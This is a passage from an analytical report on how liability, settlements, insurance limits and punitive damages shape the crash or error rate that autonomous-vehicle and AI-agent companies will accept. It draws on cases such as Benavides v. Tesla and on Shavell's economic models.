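The company also has ten similar claims waiting. Losing this trial would add $20,000 to the cost of settling each of them, and winning would save $10,000 on each. On average, a trial would therefore add $110,000 to the cost of the other claims (0.7 × $200,000 − 0.3 × $100,000). With X at $110,000, the company should pay up to $580,000 to settle this claim. If the two sides split the difference, they settle for $425,000.

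To get the cost of the error, the company should add the cost of its legal work before settling, say $25,000, and then allow for victims who never make a claim. If 80 percent of people hurt this way make a claim, each error costs the company an average of $360,000.

This estimate is sensitive to punitive damages even though they are rare. If one winning verdict in ten included them instead of one in forty, the settlement would rise from $425,000 to $530,000.

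Splitting the difference is only a convenient assumption. In bargaining, at least, deep pockets help the defendant, because a large company can wait for years, while a plaintiff who can't work and is behind on her rent may take an offer near her minimum.

X can also be negative. If the pedestrian had only a 20 percent chance of winning, a trial would probably make the ten other claims cheaper, by $40,000 on average. The company might then prefer a trial even if settling would cost it less on this claim.

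### Which claims reach a jury

When both sides agree about p and D, there is always a price that suits them both, because the defendant's maximum exceeds the plaintiff's minimum by Cp + Cd + X. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that the gap closes:

(plaintiff's estimate of p − defendant's estimate of p) × D > Cp + Cd + X

In the taxi example the right-hand side is $310,000 and D is $500,000, so the two estimates would have to differ by 62 percentage points for the case to go to trial. In a case with $50 million at stake, where the two sides would spend $3 million between them on a trial and neither cares about precedent, a difference of six points is enough. Legal costs rise with the stakes but usually not in proportion, so a modest disagreement is more likely to send a large claim to trial than a small one.

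The cases that juries decide also tend to be close ones, as George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). If video shows a taxi running a red light and hitting a pedestrian, the company settles, and if the pedestrian was plainly at fault, no lawyer takes her case. The remaining disputes could go either way, so plaintiffs may win about half of all trials whether most injured people have good claims or hardly any do.

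That prediction assumes both sides have the same amount at stake. A company worried about precedent will pay well to settle its weakest cases and go to trial with its strongest, so its trial record will look better than its claims as a whole. A company therefore can't price an injury by averaging verdicts. Its own settled claims are a much better guide, but outsiders rarely see them because most large settlements are confidential.

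### What a driver's insurance limit does to the price

Now suppose the same pedestrian is hit by a private driver with a $30,000 policy and no savings. She could win $500,000 in court and still collect only $30,000. A trial would cost her $80,000, so she has no reason to seek one.

The insurer will usually pay the whole $30,000 for an injury this serious. In many states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle within the policy limit can owe the entire judgment, however large, and paying the limit early avoids that risk. The settlement is then $30,000, compared with $425,000 from the taxi company for the same injury, with the same evidence and jurors.

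In principle, an injured person could pursue the driver's wages or house. But the Connecticut injury lawyers whom law professor Tom Baker interviewed for *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law in Action* (2001) said they seldom took a defendant's own money once the insurer had paid its limit, unless the defendant had behaved very badly. The policy limit is therefore the practical ceiling on most claims against ordinary drivers.

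The minimum insurance cover that drivers must carry for injuries to one person is $15,000 in Pennsylvania, $25,000 in Arizona, $30,000 in California and $50,000 in North Carolina. Florida doesn't require most drivers to carry any cover for injuries to others. Many drivers buy more than the minimum, but the Insurance Research Council estimated that 15.4 percent of American drivers had no insurance in 2023 and that another 18 percent had too little for the injuries they caused. Some victims can claim on their own policies instead, but that money doesn't come from the careless driver.

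The limit matters only for serious injuries. Suppose a group of drivers with $30,000 policies causes nine injuries with losses of $20,000 each and one with losses of $400,000. If everyone claims, the drivers' insurers pay the nine small claims in full and $30,000 on the large one, or $210,000 in total. A taxi company that caused the same ten injuries and paid for all the losses would pay $580,000. The company would pay less than three times as much as the insurers overall, but more than thirteen times as much for the worst injury.

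### Large verdicts against trucking companies

In trucking, where a person drives and a company can pay, some verdicts are far above the minimum insurance, which federal rules set at $750,000 for most interstate carriers. According to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, a Texas judge confirmed a $604 million verdict in the fall of 2026 against C.H. Robinson, a freight broker that matches loads with other companies' trucks. Law360's *Schneider Fights $47M Verdict In Ga. Crash Death Appeal* describes an award against a freight company and its driver to a woman whose husband died in a 2017 crash. Cases like that one involve human drivers, so some of the huge verdicts that people fear from autonomous vehicles would happen anyway.

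Lawyers and insurers call awards like these "nuclear verdicts", a term that usually means awards of more than $10 million. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an article by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, discusses what a large award against the carmaker might mean for autonomous trucks.

Most of the organizations that track large verdicts want fewer of them. The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, published an influential list in 2020. It reported that the average among trucking verdicts above $1 million rose from $2.3 million in 2010 to $22.3 million in 2018. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, publishes its own studies and files briefs for companies appealing large awards. Plaintiffs' lawyers have the opposite interest, but they also publicize their biggest wins to attract clients.

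The verdicts on these lists are real, but their average is a poor guide to the usual cost of a crash because it leaves out every award under $1 million, every settlement and every defense win. Inflation also pushes more verdicts over a fixed $10 million threshold each year. And a company may never pay the amount listed. In 2018 a Texas jury awarded about $90 million against the carrier Werner after a pickup slid across an icy highway into the path of its truck, but the Texas Supreme Court threw out the award in 2025.

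Because giant verdicts are rare, they can add less to the average cost of a crash than their size suggests. More than 5,000 people a year die in American crashes involving large trucks. If juries returned twenty $50 million verdicts a year and defendants paid them in full, the total would be $1 billion, or about $200,000 per death. A large carrier can treat that as a cost of doing business. A single $50 million verdict would bankrupt a small carrier, so its owner may care much more about the worst case than the average.

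### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most important American verdict on automated driving so far concerns a system that a person was supposed to supervise. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, which overrode the speed control but left the steering on.

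He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped to look at the stars and were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and left Angulo with broken bones and a brain injury.

McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. The case against Tesla, the defendant with money, depended on what else the car could have done. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access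 roads, yet the software allowed it on Card Sound Road.

The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" in the three months McGee had owned it. In each, Autopilot shut off for the rest of a drive because he had ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it on again. Tesla later introduced a seven-day suspension for drivers who misuse the system. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the later restrictions would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day. If so, a cheap software change might have prevented the crash, though McGee could also have dropped his phone while driving without Autopilot.

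In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Florida makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed $42.57 million in compensatory damages. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

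Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing. Tesla's liability for the same car and the same division of blame could therefore range from zero to $243 million, depending on who was hurt.

### What the jury may have been punishing

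Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In a case about a car's design, the manufacturer must have shown a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known for years that drivers were misusing Autopilot. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't respond to the recommendation or keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs also pointed to Tesla's advertising, including a video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

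Tesla had a serious argument against punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system was state of the art and met every industry standard. Judge Beth Bloom let the Benavides jury consider them anyway. She noted that the *Banner* plaintiffs had not yet gathered their evidence, while the Benavides plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that other carmakers had done so. Tesla replied that those carmakers' systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed more safeguards.

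The jury may also have been punishing how Tesla behaved after the crash. A forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered data and video from the car that Tesla had said it didn't have. Tesla called this an honest mistake, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). Cummings, a witness for the plaintiffs, said in a podcast interview a few days after the verdict that she thought the punitive award was for covering up the data. She couldn't know what the jurors discussed, but Tesla (2025) itself complained that opposing lawyers had repeatedly raised the missing data in their closing argument, even though the judge considered it irrelevant to punitive damages.

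If Cummings is right, part of the $200 million was a penalty for how Tesla handled evidence. A company could avoid that part by preserving its crash data and handing it over, without making its cars any safer. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports in a critical article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, that the judge also sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data.

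### The appeal and the cap

On February 20, 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's findings. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, argued that a company shouldn't pay them if it met industry standards, worked to reduce the risk and wasn't mainly to blame. Meeting industry standards would be a weak test for new technology, because an industry can be slow to write standards and its largest companies help write them. But a carmaker that followed the accepted standard can fairly claim that its conduct was far from manslaughter.

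Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages awarded to each claimant. Tesla argues that the limit should be three times its own share of the compensatory damages, or $127.71 million. If the limit is three times the full $129 million, it is $387 million, and the jury's $200 million award stands. Bloom used the full amount, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026).

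Tesla's argument is stronger. Under the other reading, a defendant that was 1 percent to blame for $1 million of losses would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages. In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), a smoking case, Florida's supreme court also compared the punitive award with the defendant's reduced share of the compensation, though it didn't expressly decide how the cap works.

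Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive award to no more than its share of the compensation. The US Supreme Court suggested such a one-to-one ratio in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) for cases in which the compensation is already substantial, but it didn't make the ratio a fixed rule. These are the amounts Tesla would owe, before interest and legal fees:

| Result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
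|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A company in Tesla's position generally can't pass punitive damages on to an insurer, because Florida, California and some other states don't let companies insure against punishment for their own misconduct.

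### Was it a mistake to refuse $60 million?

The plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million on May 30, 2025, two months before the verdict. Tesla refused, according to Reuters' *Tesla rejected $60 million settlement before losing $243 million Autopilot verdict* (2025). The plaintiffs then asked the court to make Tesla pay their legal fees from the date of the offer. Florida law allows this when a defendant rejects an offer and then loses by a large enough margin, which makes refusing a reasonable offer more expensive.

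Leaving aside legal fees and precedent, settling for $60 million made financial sense if Tesla expected a loss at trial to cost $242.57 million and thought its chance of losing was above 25 percent. If it expected a court to reduce the total to $170.28 million, that chance had to be above 35 percent. Without punitive damages, Tesla would have owed less than $60 million even if it lost.

Tesla had reasons for optimism. It had won two Autopilot trials in 2023, the *Banner* decision was three months old, and Bloom didn't rule that the jury could consider punitive damages until June 26. Refusing the offer was therefore a defensible risk given the known stakes, although it probably gave too little weight to X. The trial exposed Tesla's internal evidence to reporters and to lawyers with similar cases. Miguel Custodio, a car-crash lawyer who wasn't involved in the case, told the Associated Press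 that the verdict would "open the floodgates".

### How much of the verdict applies to a driverless car

A driverless taxi has no driver like George McGee to share the liability. If such a taxi had caused the same crash and a jury had valued the injuries the same way, the company might have owed all $129 million in compensation instead of a third. Cummings similarly said on the podcast that Tesla had been able to dodge responsibility because "the driver was the scapegoat".

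The case for punitive damages against a robotaxi company would be weaker, however. The plaintiffs' main complaint was that Tesla encouraged drivers to trust a system that still needed their attention and then did too little when they stopped paying it. A robotaxi company doesn't ask its passengers to supervise the car. It could still face punitive damages if it ignored a known defect or hid crash data, but a jury would need different evidence.

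The $129 million is also a poor estimate of the harm from a typical fatal crash. It covers one death and one severe injury, and it is nearly ten times the Department of Transportation's value for preventing a death. The two figures measure different things, because a jury compensates particular people for grief and pain after a crash, while the department estimates how much people will pay beforehand to reduce a small risk. Even so, a company that assumed every serious crash would cost as much as the Benavides award would badly overestimate its costs.

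### Tesla's other cases

Tesla's two wins in 2023 show how much outcomes depend on the facts of each case. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who said Autopilot had steered her Model S into the median of a city street and injured her face. It was believed to be the first such case to reach trial (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla’s Autopilot caused a crash*).

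The second trial, in Riverside, California, was the first in the United States over a death allegedly involving Autopilot, according to Reuters' *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash* (2023). Micah Lee's Model 3 left a freeway in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. The survivors' lawyers blamed a manufacturing defect for a sudden swerve. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had turned Autopilot on (Fortune, 2023). The jury found for Tesla on its fourth day of deliberation. These cases were easier for Tesla to defend than Benavides, in which two bystanders had done nothing to cause the crash and Autopilot was undoubtedly on.

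Tesla settled two further lawsuits in 2026. One was over the death of Johna Story, a 71-year-old who had got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla Model Y hit her at high speed while using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that the driver must still supervise. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the lawsuit had recently settled on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (July 1, 2026). Tesla had good reason to avoid a jury trial, because federal regulators are still investigating whether the system fails to notice when glare, dust or fog impairs its cameras.

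The other lawsuit concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S ran into a fire truck parked across a California freeway with its lights flashing. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The judge had let the family's misrepresentation claims proceed and had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". Tesla settled in September, less than two months before the trial date, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*.

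The Benavides verdict may have frightened Tesla into settling, but Tesla was already settling cases before then to avoid the publicity of a trial. Two settlements also don't show that the price went up, because nobody outside the negotiations knows what Tesla paid.

### The missing driverless verdict

No jury appears to have decided an injury claim over a car with nobody at the wheel, so the best available evidence of what such a claim is worth comes from a settlement. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The human driver fled. According to press reports in 2024, Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

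California's minimum insurance at the time was $15,000 per injured person. Even if the police had caught the driver who first hit the pedestrian, a policy at that minimum would have paid her less than a five-hundredth of what Cruise reportedly did. Some of the difference reflects the taxi's own error in dragging her. Some of it probably reflects Cruise's incentive to settle, because the company was already under investigation over what it had told regulators about the crash and had a great deal to lose from a public trial.

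### Small losses and small companies

A dispute over a software agent can easily cost more than the loss that caused it. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice was worth $650.88, less than a lawyer would charge for a morning's work. Under the settlement formula, the airline should have paid at once, because Cd alone was larger than the claim and X was larger still. It offered a $200 coupon instead and lost the case, which lawyers around the world now cite as a precedent.

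If an agent overcharges 100,000 customers by $20 each, it causes $2 million of harm but perhaps no lawsuits, because most people do nothing about a loss that small. A class action, in which one case covers everyone affected, can turn those losses into a claim worth a lawyer's time, but judges don't always allow one. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, broke up a class action by consumers who said Tesla had misled them about its cars' self-driving abilities, Law360 reported. Many software contracts also require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator. The same error can therefore cost the company responsible almost nothing or more than $2 million, depending on a contract clause.

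The company behind a software agent may not have much money either. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank can sell a payments agent without insurance for the agent's errors. If the agent sends $400,000 of a customer's money to a fraudster, the start-up, like the driver with the $30,000 policy, can't cover the loss, so the customer's lawyer will look for a bank to sue.

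## From expected payouts to the error rate a company will accept

Once a company has estimated what a crash will cost, it can work out how many crashes it can afford. That limit may be much stricter or looser than the risk-based bar, mainly because the company pays for the injuries its cars cause but gains from the injuries they prevent only if someone used to pay for them.

### One fleet, two limits

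In an illustrative example, a fleet of driverless taxis replaces human drivers who would cause 100 injury crashes a year over the same miles. Each crash would cause $500,000 of harm, for a total of $50 million a year. The fleet also saves $40 million a year in other costs, mostly drivers' time.

If we count everyone's costs, replacing the human drivers is worth $90 million before subtracting the cost of the fleet's own crashes. Each crash costs $500,000, so deployment is worthwhile if the fleet has fewer than 180. A fleet could meet this bar and still injure more people than human drivers do, because the $40 million of savings offsets the cost of 80 crashes. The people who save the money are often not the people who get hit, so a regulator might prefer to ignore the savings, which would set the bar at 100 crashes.

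The company does the same sum with its own prices:

Company's limit = (H × d + S) ÷ c

H is the number of crashes human drivers would cause, d is the average liability cost of each of those crashes, S is the other savings, and c is the company's average cost per crash, including crashes where another driver was to blame and the company pays nothing. The old liability bill, H × d, counts as a gain because the company can collect it in fares from people who give up their cars and stop paying insurance premiums.

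Suppose human drivers' insurers paid $100,000 per crash and the company will pay $1 million, giving payout ratios of 0.2 and 2. If the human drivers had 100 crashes, replacing them with the fleet removes a $10 million liability bill. The fleet also saves another $40 million, so the company can afford 50 crashes. Without those savings, it could afford only 10. A fleet with Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would have 18, so at these payouts even that fleet would need some of the savings to break even.

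The limit changes a great deal with who paid before and what the company pays now:

| Situation | Liability bill removed | Company's cost per crash or error | Limit | Limit without savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces insured private drivers, pays twice the harm | $10 million | $1 million | 50 | 10 |
| Replaces insured private drivers, pays exactly the harm | $10 million | $500,000 | 100 | 20 |
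| Replaces its own employees, pays twice the harm as before | $100 million | $1 million | 140 | 100 |
| Causes harm that is hard to sue over | $10 million | $25,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Risk-based bar, for comparison | $50 million of harm | $500,000 of harm | 180 | 100 |

### Harm that nobody used to pay for

A company that pays exactly the harm it causes still stops at 100 crashes, well short of 180. Its own crashes have the right price, but the human drivers' insurers covered only $10 million of the $50 million of harm. The other $40 million fell on victims, their families and whoever paid their medical bills. Preventing that harm is a real gain, but the company can't collect it. With 150 crashes, the fleet would leave society $15 million better off and the company $25 million worse off. (The limit matches the human drivers' 100 crashes only because the savings happen to equal the unpaid harm.)

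A delivery firm that replaces its own drivers is in a better position because it was already paying $1 million for each of their crashes, so it saves that full amount for every crash it avoids. Its limit is 140 instead of 180 because it pays twice as much per crash, so the same $40 million of savings covers 40 extra crashes instead of 80. Without the savings, the limit would be 100 whatever the price per crash, as long as a machine's crash cost the firm the same as a driver's. If a machine's crash cost 1.56 times as much, the rough figure from Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiments with judges, the limit with savings would fall from 140 to 90.

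The $25,000 case is closer to some office software. Suppose people doing a job would make 100 serious errors a year, each spreading $500,000 of losses over thousands of customers, few of whom would ever sue. If a company paid $25,000 for each of its agent's errors, the agent could make 2,000 a year before it became more expensive than employees. Those errors would do $1 billion of harm for a benefit of $90 million. If the employees' errors had also cost the company only $25,000 each, the limit would still be 1,700. Most of that limit comes from savings on wages, so even a modest saving could make a very bad agent profitable, unless customers noticed and left.

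No single payout sets both parts of the safety bar correctly when human drivers pay for only a fifth of the harm they cause. If a company paid about $278,000 a crash, it would start at the right point of 180 crashes, but it would skip precautions that cost more than $278,000 even when they would prevent $500,000 of harm. If it paid the full $500,000, it would buy the right precautions but start too late. The two bars agree on both points only if human drivers also pay for all their harm, or if somebody pays the company for the difference.

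The law rarely provides for such a payment. Porat (2009) explains in *Private Production of Public Goods* that people must pay for the harms they wrongfully cause but can seldom recover anything for benefits nobody asked for. Dari-Mattiacci (2009) describes the missing counterpart in *Negative Liability*, a rule under which those who gain from someone's activity would owe that person money. Such a rule would be hard to apply to traffic, because nobody knows which pedestrians would otherwise have been hit. *The Domain of Torts* disputes the usual view that tort law considers only harms, and argues that tort rules depend on whether the defendant was seeking a private or a public benefit. Even on that account, a public benefit might reduce what a company owes for a crash but wouldn't entitle it to payment for preventing one.

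Passengers may pay for part of the benefit. If $15 million of the unpaid harm had fallen on people who now ride in the taxis, and they paid that much more in fares to avoid it, the limit in the first example would rise from 50 to 65. But most people think they drive better than average, so passengers would probably pay less than the extra safety is worth.

The 0.2 payout ratio for human drivers is invented, but national figures suggest it isn't too low. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, American crashes cost $340 billion in 2019, or $1.37 trillion including lost quality of life (Claims Journal, 2023). KOZE's *NHTSA*, a radio station's copy of the agency's announcement, puts private insurers' share of the costs at about 54 percent. If that share applies to the $340 billion, insurers paid about $184 billion, or 13 cents per dollar of total harm. Some of that money came from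 the victims' own policies, so liability insurers paid less. On the other hand, the total includes injuries that careless drivers did to themselves, for which they owe nothing.

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) derives a launch rule of the same form from an economic model of a carmaker that can develop a driverless car and sell it alongside conventional ones. The car goes on sale once its accident rate falls to a threshold, which is a fraction. The numerator is the extra value that the keenest buyers see in the car, plus the part of conventional crash costs that drivers bear. The denominator is the part of the cost of a driverless crash that the maker and buyers bear between them. With the paper's figures for the US car market, a maker with no liability could start selling at an accident rate roughly 60 percent above that of conventional cars. A maker that paid for all the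 harm would have to get about 10 percent below the conventional rate.

### Care after deployment

Once the fleet is running, the old liability bill no longer matters. The company compares the cost of a precaution with the payouts it would avoid, so it will spend up to c, the payout per crash, to prevent one crash. If it pays $1 million per crash, it will buy a $900,000 precaution that prevents one crash with $500,000 of harm, wasting $400,000. If it pays $25,000 per error, it will skip a $100,000 fix that would prevent three errors and $1.5 million of harm, because the fix would save it only $75,000.

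Small mistakes in the payout ratio may not change how much safety a company buys. The earlier fleet can buy safety in blocks of $1 million, each injury does $400,000 of harm, and the right choice is two blocks. The company will buy the first block if an injury costs it at least $200,000, the second at about $333,000 and the third at $1 million. Any payout between $333,000 and $1 million therefore leads to the right choice. If an injury cost the company only $30,000, the limit on a minimum driver's policy, the company would buy no safety.

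The ideal payout is also somewhat more than the victim's loss, because lawsuits take up lawyers' and courts' time. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economic theory, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. If a crash does $500,000 of harm and leads to $200,000 of legal costs on all sides, preventing it is worth $700,000. A company that pays $1 million then overpays by $300,000, not $500,000.

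Crashes between two driverless cars cause a different problem. Suppose the people in each car lose $25,000 and each manufacturer has to compensate the people in the other car. The crash costs $50,000, but neither manufacturer pays more than $25,000. A company that owned both cars would pay the full amount. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) models a world where all cars are autonomous and finds that this kind of strict liability would leave accident risks about where they would be with no liability at all. Without liability, people would want safer cars because they would bear their own $25,000 losses. With liability, they would pay the same $25,000 through the price of using the car. The problem matters little while most other cars have human drivers.

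Customers can also push a company to be careful. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, a maker with no liability still spends on safety, because buyers who expect to bear crash costs will pay less for a dangerous car. But according to Shavell's survey, if customers know only the average risk in an industry, a company that makes its product safer can't charge more for it, so it has no reason to do so. A bank's customers can't see how often its payments agent makes mistakes, and a pedestrian isn't the taxi company's customer.

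### Negligence and the decision to deploy

The analysis so far assumes that the company pays the same average amount for every crash, as it would under strict liability. Under negligence, its cost per crash, c, depends on its own conduct. If the company takes the care that courts require, and courts judge that care correctly, c falls to zero and the formula sets no limit on the error rate.

The classic analysis is Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, which separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Let x be the cost of care on each trip, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm. If z trips bring a benefit of b(z), society gains

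b(z) − z × (x + p(x) × h)

Strict liability and negligence both lead the injurer to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, however, a careful injurer pays only the cost of care, x, so he makes too many trips. Under strict liability, he also pays for the expected harm, p(x) × h, so he stops when another trip is worth less than its full cost.

In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents they still have. Competition keeps their fares down to the cost of running the taxis, and the low fares attract too many passengers. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, with $500,000 of harm in each, a five-mile ride causes $1.68 of harm on average. Under negligence, someone who values the ride at a dollar more than the fare will take it, and society will lose a net 68 cents.

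Deploying an agent is a decision of this kind. Suppose the illustrative fleet has every worthwhile precaution and would still have 250 crashes. It should stay off the road, because it would cause $125 million of harm and produce $90 million of benefit. Under a perfectly accurate negligence rule, the company would deploy it anyway, because it would pay for none of the crashes and gain $50 million.

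Courts could close this gap by asking whether the company should have been driving at all. Shavell thinks they avoid the question because they would have to decide how many miles people ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. The same gap affects any choice that courts don't examine. A plaintiff can point to a better sensor already on sale, but it is much harder to show that the company should have spent more on inventing one. So under negligence a company may do too little safety research.

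An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the argument to carmakers. Even a car without defects will sometimes crash, and under a negligence-based rule its maker ignores those crashes when deciding how many cars to sell. This holds only if courts recognize when a car has no defects. If plaintiffs can nearly always name a precaution the company didn't take, as Marchant and Lindor predict, the company pays for most of its crashes and the formula applies again.

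Unpredictable court rulings can also make a company too careful. Suppose a company has taken due care and its remaining crashes do $800,000 of harm a year, but there is a 30 percent chance that a jury will wrongly find it careless. Spending $100,000 on extra tests and documents might reduce that chance to 5 percent. This would lower the company's expected payouts by $200,000, even if the tests prevented no injuries.

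Strict liability has a problem of its own when only the safer option pays in full. Shavell measures harm against not engaging in the activity at all, so a taxi ride gets no credit for replacing a more dangerous car trip. With the payouts from the first example, the liability costs of a five-mile trip would be:

| | Average harm | Liability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi at Waymo's crash rate | $1.68 | $3.35 |
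| Human driver at the benchmark rate | $9.43 | $1.89 |

The driverless trip does less than a fifth of the harm but costs $1.46 more in liability. A passenger who chooses by price may take the more dangerous trip. Strict liability would work better if the alternative were walking, or if human drivers also paid for the harm they caused.

Pedestrians also affect the risk of an accident by choosing how far to walk. The taxi company and the pedestrian would each have to bear the whole loss from an accident to choose the right number of trips and the right amount of walking. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the loss and each side's care can achieve both. Strict liability is the better compromise when reducing the injurer's activity matters more than reducing the victim's. This seems to be the case for taxis and pedestrians, since walking down a street is an ordinary part of life. But American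 courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both uncommon and dangerous. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

### Punitive damages as a multiplier

Punitive damages have a simple use in this model. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, argue that deterrence ordinarily calls for them only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If courts hold a company liable in only a fraction q of the cases where they should, total damages in those cases should be

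h ÷ q

The company then expects to pay q × (h ÷ q), which equals h. If it causes $500,000 of harm and has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, damages should be $2 million, of which $1.5 million is punitive.

The harm that costs a company $25,000 on average fits this pattern if one victim in 20 recovers $500,000 and the others recover nothing. The multiplier is then 20, so the successful victim should receive $10 million. That would raise the company's average cost to $500,000 an error and lower its limit from 2,000 errors to 100. A jury might find $9.5 million in punitive damages hard to justify for a $500,000 loss, and many states wouldn't allow it. If punitive damages were capped at three times compensatory damages, as in Florida, the average cost would be only $100,000 and the limit would be 500 errors.

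A robotaxi company is much less likely to escape liability. Its cars record their crashes, and federal rules require it to report them. If 80 percent of victims with good claims receive compensation, the multiplier is 1.25. Even that multiplier would be too high if settlements already exceeded the victims' losses.

The theory gives some support to the punitive award in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla's total liability of $242.57 million was 5.7 times its share of the compensation. That would be the right multiple if carmakers paid in only about 18 percent of the cases where they should. Nobody knows the real figure, but a company that fails to produce its crash data makes it harder for victims to prove their claims. Shavell writes in his survey that concealment is a good reason for punitive damages, but that someone who causes harm in a noticeable way shouldn't have to pay them.

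A defendant's wealth doesn't enter the formula. Polinsky and Shavell criticize the law for emphasizing wealth and how reprehensible the conduct was, because this emphasis is inconsistent with deterrence. They also doubt that large awards punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often pay them while the employees responsible receive no extra punishment. A jury may have a good moral reason to punish an executive, but an award that raises passengers' fares is a poor way to do it.

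The multiplier is hard to use. A jury sees one case and has no way to count the victims who never sued. If it guesses that a company escapes liability nine times out of ten when the company actually escapes five times out of ten, the award will be five times what it should be.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes the company keeps the savings, but competition may force it to pass them on as lower fares. The limit stays the same because the company and its passengers together still save $50 million, and the fleet is viable as long as its crashes cost less than that.

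Differences between passengers matter more, because a company can begin with the people who gain most from its service. Suppose they account for a tenth of the miles and their savings are twice the average. Human drivers would cause 10 crashes on those miles, for a total of $1 million in liability, and the savings would be $8 million. Together, that $9 million would cover nine crashes at $1 million each, or 90 for every 100 that human drivers would cause, compared with 50 for the whole market. Competition can raise the limit too. If starting a year early would win customers worth $60 million in later profits, the company could afford 110 crashes across the whole market in that year, more than the 100 that human drivers would cause.

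A company's promise to pay for its crashes may be evidence that its crash rate is low. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, from the opinion newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that accepting liability in advance separates companies that are ready to deploy from those that are bluffing. At $1 million a crash, a fleet with $50 million in gains would keep $32 million after 18 crashes but lose $10 million after 60. Only the safer company could afford the promise for long, though a rich company with more crashes could sustain it at a loss for a few years.

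The model also assumes that the company cares only about averages. That is roughly true of investors who hold shares in many companies, but a manager who could lose her job over one verdict may be more cautious. Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium. If an insurer charges 25 percent more than the claims it expects, the cost per crash rises from $1 million to $1.25 million and the limit falls from 50 to 40.

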